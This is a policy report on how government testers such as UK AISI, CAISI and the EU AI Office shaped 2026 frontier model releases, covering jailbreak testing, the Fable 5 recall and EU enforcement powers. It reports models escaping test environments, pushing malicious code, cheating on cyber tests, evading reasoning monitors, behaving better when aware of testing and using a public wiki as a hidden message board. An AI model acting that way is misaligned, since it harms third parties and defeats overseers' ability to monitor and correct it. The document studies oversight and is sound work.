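The same system card also reports other testers' results. In a public competition that offered rewards for jailbreaks, people made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. A private competition produced 2,000 submissions and no successes. The security company 10a Labs failed after about 20 hours. Another company, Trajectory Labs, found a way to complete one realistic hacking task, but needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version of the safeguards.

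UK AISI's partial success within hours is hard to compare with these results because the conditions were different. Competition participants could not automate their attacks through the usual programming interface or go back a step after the safeguards blocked them. Many of the outside testers attacked Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with similar but not identical safeguards. They were also trying to complete whole tasks, whereas UK AISI's first success was with single requests. UK AISI warned that the time it took does not measure how strong Fable 5's safeguards are compared with others.

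The fairest comparison is with an unnamed partner that tested the final safeguards using single requests. It tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests. UK AISI, however, succeeded on single requests with a jailbreak its own staff had developed. This suggests that testers who try only known attacks can miss faults that more inventive testers would find.

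### Would another tester have found the same faults?

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that CAISI had to innovate to find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which suggests that OpenAI's own staff might have missed them for some time. GPT-5.6 is harder to judge because OpenAI did not publish how many faults the private firms found, or how many of those UK AISI also found.

That overlap would be worth publishing, because it could also give a rough estimate of how many faults remain. Biologists use the same method to count fish: they mark some, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If one tester finds *a* faults, another finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, the estimated total is

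*a* × *b* / *c*.

Suppose private firms find 12 jailbreaks and a government team finds 10, with two in common. The estimated total is 60. Together the testers have found 20, so about 40 remain. If all ten of the government team's jailbreaks had been on the firms' list, the estimate would be 12, and the team would have found nothing new. The method assumes that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

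Faults that developers leave unrepaired are also less likely to become public, sometimes for good reason, since publishing them would help criminals. As with withheld government reports, the published record can then mislead even if all of it is true. For example, if a developer repaired 18 of 30 reported faults (60%) but described only 15 repairs and one failure, its repair rate would appear to be 94%.

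The public record shows signs of this problem. OpenAI described the quick repair of ChatGPT Agent in a post about the benefits of cooperation, while UK AISI reported that nobody had verified GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

Even a developer's honest summary can differ from the tester's own account. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says UK AISI found attempted cheating in cyber tests at rates of 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5, which makes the new model look better. In UK AISI's study twelve days later, the rates were 12.6% and 11.4%, which makes the new model look slightly worse. The two accounts probably use different sets of runs, but a reader who saw only one would think the ranking was more certain than it is.

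### Faults in how a model behaves

A developer can update a filter in hours, but changing how a model behaves usually takes new training. Mythos 5's conduct in the UK AISI incident of July 2026 was a fault in the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's later simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. That is a large improvement, but a rate of 30% is still a serious fault. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world.

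It is also unclear how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. The two possible reasons are better training and greater awareness of being tested. If the models were more aware of being tested, they might behave well in a simulation and badly elsewhere.

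UK AISI could not check Mythos 5.1 before its release because Anthropic reportedly did not share it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Kelly's claim can be true only of models after Claude 3.

The decision is puzzling because UK AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 even when access was otherwise limited to selected American organisations. It came soon after the July incident and Anthropic's pause in outside cyber testing, but neither has been established as the reason. An outside partner did find that Mythos 5.1 had got out of its test environment far enough to read files elsewhere, a fault Anthropic rated low in severity. Other testers can therefore do some of this work when a government body is absent.

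OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why a government tester should also publish its own results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's system flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. On 28 September, AISI published results from its own simulation, in which Astra attempted unauthorised software supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

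Both results can be correct, because a model may behave better in everyday work and worse in one dangerous situation. But customers who read only OpenAI's overview would not have known about the dangerous situation, and UK AISI's finding came 25 days after customers could start using the model.

Some findings do not lead to a fix, even when the developer takes them seriously. In its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AISI found that monitors were much more reliable when they could read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. Two months later, OpenAI reported that its next model, Astra, was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. OpenAI added more monitoring and kept investigating, but reading the model's reasoning, the safeguard UK AISI had found most useful, was less reliable for Astra than for Sol.

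### What system cards credit to each government

In July 2026, Transformer observed that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is consistent with the layout of Anthropic's card, which has four sections on UK AISI's work and none devoted to CAISI.

| System card | Credited to UK AISI | Credited to CAISI |
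|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Scores on cyber tasks and simulated attacks | Cyber testing by hand, described without scores |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tests of cyber ability, safeguards, alignment and how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning | No section of its own |
| GPT-5.6 | Tests of cyber ability, alignment and monitoring; universal cyber jailbreaks | No vulnerabilities |

Transformer took the difference as a sign that UK AISI was better at this work, and said it routinely finds faults that other agencies miss. That may be true, since UK AISI has far more people and money. But a system card is a poor measure of what CAISI found, because the developer decides what to print and CAISI can work in classified settings, where its findings might never be published.

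Timing may also have mattered. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model only days before the company took it offline. By then Anthropic had finished the model's card or was about to, so the card would not have included any late findings. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 shows that its staff could find serious faults when a developer gave them the opportunity.

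Later documents still mention UK AISI but do not settle how the two bodies compare. Anthropic says the institute tested Claude Opus 5 on simulated networks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for Fable 5.2, released in November, also has a section on UK AISI's tests, so the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 did not end the relationship. OpenAI's short overview of GPT-6 Astra mentions external jailbreak testing but names no government body. The pattern Transformer noticed comes from two companies' cards in one summer and may not hold for Google's Gemini 4 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

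### Changes in how developers test

A government body could have a longer-lasting effect by changing how developers test all their models. UK AISI has tried to do this by giving away its tools. In April 2024 it released Inspect, a framework for running tests on language models, and added a collection of ready-made tests that November. Since then it has published software for isolating AI agents during tests, reading transcripts and deciding when a test has run long enough.

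These releases show what developers could use, but not whether they use it. Download figures would not show this either, because universities, start-ups and other governments can use the same software. Better evidence would be a developer's statement that it had replaced its own tests with UK AISI's, or had used Inspect to find a fault that its earlier methods missed.

One of UK AISI's methods is known to have been used in testing a commercial model. In February 2026 the institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks. Trajectory Labs then spent about five days trying it on the safeguards Anthropic was preparing for Fable 5. It got some answers to single requests and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic therefore learned how its safeguards held up against a government-developed attack without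 the government running the test.

OpenAI also seems to have given private testers a kind of access it first described giving to UK AISI. In 2025 it let the institute read its safety monitor's reasoning. In 2026 it let all four private firms testing GPT-5.6 do the same and called their access "unprecedented". UK AISI's success may have persuaded OpenAI that openness helps testers find faults faster, though OpenAI did not give that as its reason.

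OpenAI also now tests new models against jailbreaks that people found in earlier rounds, so that a repaired weakness does not return unnoticed. These probably include UK AISI's jailbreaks, since OpenAI reproduced those it received for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques. It chose the test set itself, so the figures do not show how long UK AISI would need to find a new universal jailbreak.

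Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2 includes a new test of whether the model will publish harmful content to public software registries, the online libraries where programmers download code. The tested behavior closely resembles what went wrong at UK AISI in July, when an agent tried to get malicious code into a public project. That incident may well have prompted the test, but Anthropic might have added it anyway, because its models had also reached real systems during other companies' tests that summer.

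## Has government testing ever delayed, narrowed or stopped a release?

The US government has forced one release off the market and narrowed another. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 to only about 20 approved companies. A warning from Amazon prompted the Anthropic withdrawal. CAISI's tests seem to have mattered more afterwards, when officials were deciding whether the public could use the models.

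### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 was released with fewer safeguards to selected partners for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and officials had not objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

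Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the findings. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Jassy had raised the matter on a White House call about something else, and that officials suggested telling Bessent. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cited a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

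At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The company argued that the officials had misunderstood the problem. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

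Lutnick seems to have intended this result. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rang back that night after realising the letter would take the models offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal.

The Commerce Department based the order on a 2018 law that lets it control exports of emerging technologies, a power it had apparently never used. Export specialists doubted that the law applied, because customers use these models remotely and export rules do not generally cover remote access. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

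### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Officials gave reporters a different reason, saying they no longer trusted Anthropic. One blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or pause access. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details and that the company never refused to fix anything.

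Anthropic's technical defence was that Amazon had found nothing special. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard for recalls to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

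Anthropic later tested weaker models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

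These comparisons are good evidence that Amazon had not unlocked any unusual ability, but they don't show whether someone could have extended the method. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards is more worrying than a large gap in a weaker model's, because a full jailbreak of Fable 5 would give users access to much more dangerous skills.

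Testers can investigate whether a small gap leads to a large one, and UK AISI had begun to do so before the launch. Its testers had quickly found a jailbreak for single harmful requests and had some success with several malicious steps in a row. If Anthropic described Amazon's method accurately, UK AISI's finding was more serious. Yet it did not delay the launch, and the public accounts of the June order do not mention it. The finding is also awkward for Anthropic, which wrote on 12 June that nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak with a harmful result.

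Fox Business reported, probably wrongly, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Its account conflicts with both Moussouris's and Anthropic's readings of the report. Unlocking those abilities would have been close to a universal jailbreak and a far better reason to act.

### Who made the decision

Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction, according to Axios. The senior officials Cai and Haslett name in that Friday's discussions came from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's leadership. They included Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles.

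The officials did ask the NSA for a technical opinion. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (Wired, 2026) reported that the agency believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that after this check they felt they had "proof".

The NSA was not neutral. It had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. The check was also quick, with less than a day between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the demand to remove the models. That is long enough to confirm that a known trick works and to try it on an older model. Anthropic had made that comparison with GPT-5.5 by Friday evening, but officials have not published one.

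In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave Congress an account in which CAISI could have played a larger role. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether the bureau had done the analysis, Kessler said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

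Kessler's answer does not establish that CAISI recommended the controls. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had been briefed on the model's abilities, but that this work had little influence. The timing supports that last claim. Whatever CAISI knew by 9 June, officials let the release go ahead and acted only after Amazon's warning. The order would probably have come even without CAISI.

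### What Anthropic had to change

CAISI had a larger role in the talks that followed. It joined a meeting with Anthropic's engineers on Monday 15 June, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, but the talks had stalled by the next day.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted American organisations (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable 5. This makes sense if the government's main concern was who used the model, since it could approve Mythos 5's users by name. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July after about 19 days offline.

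Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier that recognises and blocks Amazon's technique. Anthropic says it works in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase, but even a small one affects many people. If programmers send a million harmless requests a day, a rise in the share blocked from 2% to 3% blocks another 10,000.

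The security benefit is less clear, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. An attacker may still get the information in Amazon's report unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop it. The classifier is more useful for stopping people from building on Amazon's technique to reach Fable 5's stronger abilities.

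Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published the test, so the only public account is Anthropic's own one-sentence summary. If the summary is accurate about the old safeguards, it weakens the case for the controls, because the government's civilian testers considered the safeguards strong while officials had judged them inadequate.

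A US official gave Axios a less flattering account. The official said Anthropic came to Washington wanting to prove that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA told it that the changes were not good enough, and it had to make more. Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be strong in general and still fail against one known trick.

The official's account is the best evidence that CAISI affected a release, but it comes from one unnamed person in an administration that had reason to present a messy dispute as a technical review. Transformer emphasises politics, and reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access. The two accounts can be reconciled. Senior politicians appear to have decided both to stop the models and to seek their return, while CAISI and the NSA influenced how much Anthropic had to repair in between.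 CAISI's share of that influence cannot be measured, because the NSA reportedly raised the same objection.

The order also had negative effects outside the United States. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The think tank argues that cutting off allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

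### Anthropic's commitments of 30 June

In the post announcing Fable 5's return, Anthropic promised the government four things:

1. Earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff working beside the government's testers.
2. Quick notice of serious jailbreaks and misuse, new safeguards for the government to test, and its reports on threats before publication.
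3. Teams devoted to joint research, and a "significant" allocation of computing power for government testing.
4. Help in developing a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

At least some of this was part of the deal. In a letter described by DW, Lutnick wrote that the restrictions had ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively. The export controls therefore probably gave the government better access than CAISI's voluntary agreement had.

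Anthropic's promises are vague on the points that matter most to testers. It did not say how many days of access it would give, how many engineers it would lend or how much computing it would provide. It offered access to "designated government partners", which might not include CAISI. CAISI had about $15 million to spend that year, including a loan, so free computing from a company valued at $965 billion could be a large gift, but the company could withdraw it.

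Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Officials had no such scale on 12 June, and with one they could at least have explained why Amazon's finding justified a recall.

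### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the government asked it to limit the model's release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on Wednesday 24 June and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware cited sources who described the conversation as a warning not to release the model without approval.

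Two White House offices, those of the national cyber director and the science adviser, asked for a limited launch. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

OpenAI opened a preview on 26 June to around 20 companies. It wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported the company's account that it supplied names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not that officials would review each customer. Altman accepted extensive safety testing but wrote, as quoted by teiss, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking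 the customers."

CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and GPT-5.6 went on general release two days later. A White House official disputed the phrase in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

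The official was right about the formal position. The president's June order rules out compulsory licensing, and the Commerce Department sent OpenAI no equivalent of Anthropic's letter, so OpenAI could legally have refused the request. But it had good reason to fear the consequences. It had just watched officials force a rival's best models offline within a day. Lutnick had also written on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports. And when Representative Ami Bera asked in July how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

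The request delayed general release by at most 13 days. The delay may have been shorter, because OpenAI was already considering a staggered launch and planned two more weeks of human testing.

A failed test does not seem to have caused the delay. Axios' source said that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and OpenAI judged the model to be below its own "critical" level for hacking. CAISI's work came after the government stepped in, and nobody has publicly reported that it found a fault OpenAI had to fix. Its work may even have shortened the delay, because a clean result gives worried officials a reason to let the release proceed. Without testers of their own, they can only trust the company or keep waiting. But without a published report, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI's results persuaded anyone.

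### A more serious jailbreak that stopped nothing

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 while UK AISI still expected to find more universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scale helps compare those jailbreaks with the technique that led the US government to act against Fable 5. The ratings here are rough because neither set of testers has published its full methods.

| Criterion | Amazon's technique, Fable 5 | UK AISI's jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 |
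|---|---|---|
| Ability gained | Low, since weaker models could do the same | Probably high, since the model seemed to keep its full ability |
| Range of attacks | Narrow | Wide |
| Effort to turn it into an attack | Simple request, but little harmful output | Unclear, though some worked for long hacking tasks |
| Ease of discovery | Probably easy | Hard for outsiders; specialists with inside information often needed only hours |

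UK AISI's jailbreaks look worse than Amazon's technique in the first two rows, which measure what an attacker gains. The only respect in which Amazon's technique looks worse is how easily an ordinary user might find it. The US government nevertheless recalled Fable 5 and let GPT-5.6 go ahead.

There are defensible reasons for the difference. OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported and had cooperated with officials before its launch. GPT-5.6 also appeared slightly less capable than Mythos 5, according to Roytburg and Nolan. Or the officials may simply have trusted OpenAI more, which would be harder to defend.

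UK AISI's finding at least led to repairs. OpenAI could not sensibly have waited until testers found no more jailbreaks. No developer knows how to build a model that nobody can jailbreak, so GPT-5.6 might never have been released.

Someone therefore had to decide how much resistance was enough. A government could, for example, require that a skilled team fail to find a universal jailbreak in 200 hours. UK AISI could test whether a model met that standard, but it has no power to set one or to hold back a model that fails. OpenAI and American officials could hold GPT-5.6 back, but neither has published the standard they used. When a body without legal power reports a fault, others decide whether it matters, and they don't have to explain why.

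### Releases since July 2026

Developers themselves have imposed some of the strictest limits of 2026. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to 12 launch partners, then added about 40 American software companies in consultation with security agencies.

OpenAI slowed the release of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in August. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had decided that Astra did reach the critical level.

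OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the August announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations got it first, that paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, and that OpenAI kept the strongest hacking tools for a small set of trusted testers. OpenAI had made similar choices under government pressure two months earlier. It may have limited Astra purely on its own evidence, but by then it also knew what could happen to a company that officials considered careless.

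Other delays have had nothing to do with safety. In July, Google was months behind schedule with Gemini 3.5 Pro because the model had fallen short of the company's internal goals, according to PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals*. A late release is therefore not evidence that government testing delayed it, unless someone involved gives that as the reason.

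Nobody appears to have publicly traced a delay since GPT-5.6 to a government test, but such delays could have gone unnoticed. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 October, gives the government 30 days to test it, and launches on 31 October. If the company had never announced an earlier date, the public wouldn't know that the review had delayed the release by a month. The administration hasn't published its testing framework, which makes such delays harder to detect.

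Since July, the American review's only visible effect has been on Britain's testers. In September the national cyber director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) says the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. A senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not stopped UK AISI from testing Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before their release.

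The models reportedly affected were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Neither company confirmed the request to Kelly. If they complied, UK AISI could have started testing the public versions that day, but with the safeguards on and too late for its findings to change the launch.

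## Does influence follow money, staff or legal power?

If OpenAI and Anthropic held back their September models as the White House had asked, UK AISI lost early access to them without losing any money or staff. A skilled and well-funded body may therefore still depend on things it does not control, such as legal power or the support of political leaders. Comparisons of bodies in different countries so far give only weak evidence about what matters most.

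### The bodies compared

| Body | Budget | Technical staff | Legal power over developers | Access to models | Documented effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million in 2025/26; £60 million a year planned from 2026/27 | More than 100 | None | Voluntary, often before release | Repairs to OpenAI's safeguards |
| CAISSI | About $15 million in 2026, including half of a $10 million loan | Unknown; just over 20 staff of all kinds in November 2025 | None of its own | Voluntary, before and after release | Repair of ChatGPT Agent; reportedly, changes to Fable 5's safeguards |
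| EU AI Office | Unknown | Most of a safety team of about 40 | Can demand information, access and changes, and withdraw models; the Commission can impose fines | Compulsory on request since August 2026 | Replies to its questions; no known change to a release |
| Institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and India | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of the five smaller institutes may have published budgets or staff numbers that are listed here as "unknown". But without evidence of how these institutes affect developers, the comparison depends on Britain, the United States and the EU.

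The last column partly measures publicity, because the American centre publishes little about American models and a developer may repair a fault quietly.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). All developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control.

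These duties began in August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has three main powers, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as steps of increasing severity:

1. It can demand documents and information from a developer (Article 91).
2. It can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient, or if its panel of 60 independent scientists warns of a serious risk. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code (Article 92).
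3. It can order a developer to obey the rules or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict a model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it (Article 93).

The office can open talks with the developer before giving an order. If the developer promises to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises to the US government in June 2026 seem to have had no comparable legal force.

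The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, above €9 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

However, 3% of annual turnover is only about 11 days' worth. A developer racing its rivals might rather risk a fine than delay an important model by months. The power to take a model off the European market is probably a stronger threat.

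The EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act. The rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used to choose job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Neither delay affects the office's powers over frontier models.

### Who does the work in Brussels

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, put the safety team at over 40. Most of the team's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández).

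That team is larger than the whole American centre was in late 2025, but less than half the size of UK AISI's technical staff. The Commission has proposed 38 more employees for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report in which Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The safety and compliance teams together now have 72.

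The office needs technical staff even though it can compel developers to answer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter which warns that the law's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and urges the EU to learn to verify them. A developer could answer every question about a cyber test and still have used a token limit too low to show what the model could do. An inspector who had never run such a test might not think to ask about the limit.

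### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 developers and covered safety, security and copyright. Cornelißen reports that most went to companies not already in informal contact with the office. The office's safety team has about 40 people, little more than one specialist for each developer it questioned. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

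In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). That summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the EU AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

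By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or in January, according to unnamed sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

A legal dispute could limit what the investigations achieve. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc's sources think the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers questioned this in October. If the exemption applies, the AI Office will have strong powers over models on sale but much weaker powers over models a company is still testing, when changes are easiest.

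The law has at least produced information. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and in September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported one, in which its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

The Act may also have influenced companies through the EU's voluntary code of practice, which they can follow to show that they obey the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code before the office could fine them, but Meta did not. Companies that refuse to sign can expect more questions from the Commission. The signatures suggest that a law can affect companies before it takes full effect, though they do not show how much companies changed their testing.

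EU testers have also gained access to models without any known use of the new powers. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model before August, although the company knew that access would soon be compulsory.

Using the strongest powers would take political will. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The Commission's record with another law, the Digital Services Act, suggests that it may open investigations quickly but will take longer to impose fines. It opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers under that act, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

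### What the American bills would add

Congress has several proposals that would give the American centre more money, legal power or both. None was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Power over releases | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The American centre, by agreement | None | A basis in law and up to $20 million |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Licensed private auditors | Developers need not follow the auditors' advice | $100 million and a move out of NIST |
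| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models | A regulator, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before release | A licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside companies | Commerce Secretary could block a release | Binding standards and limits on the growth of capabilities |

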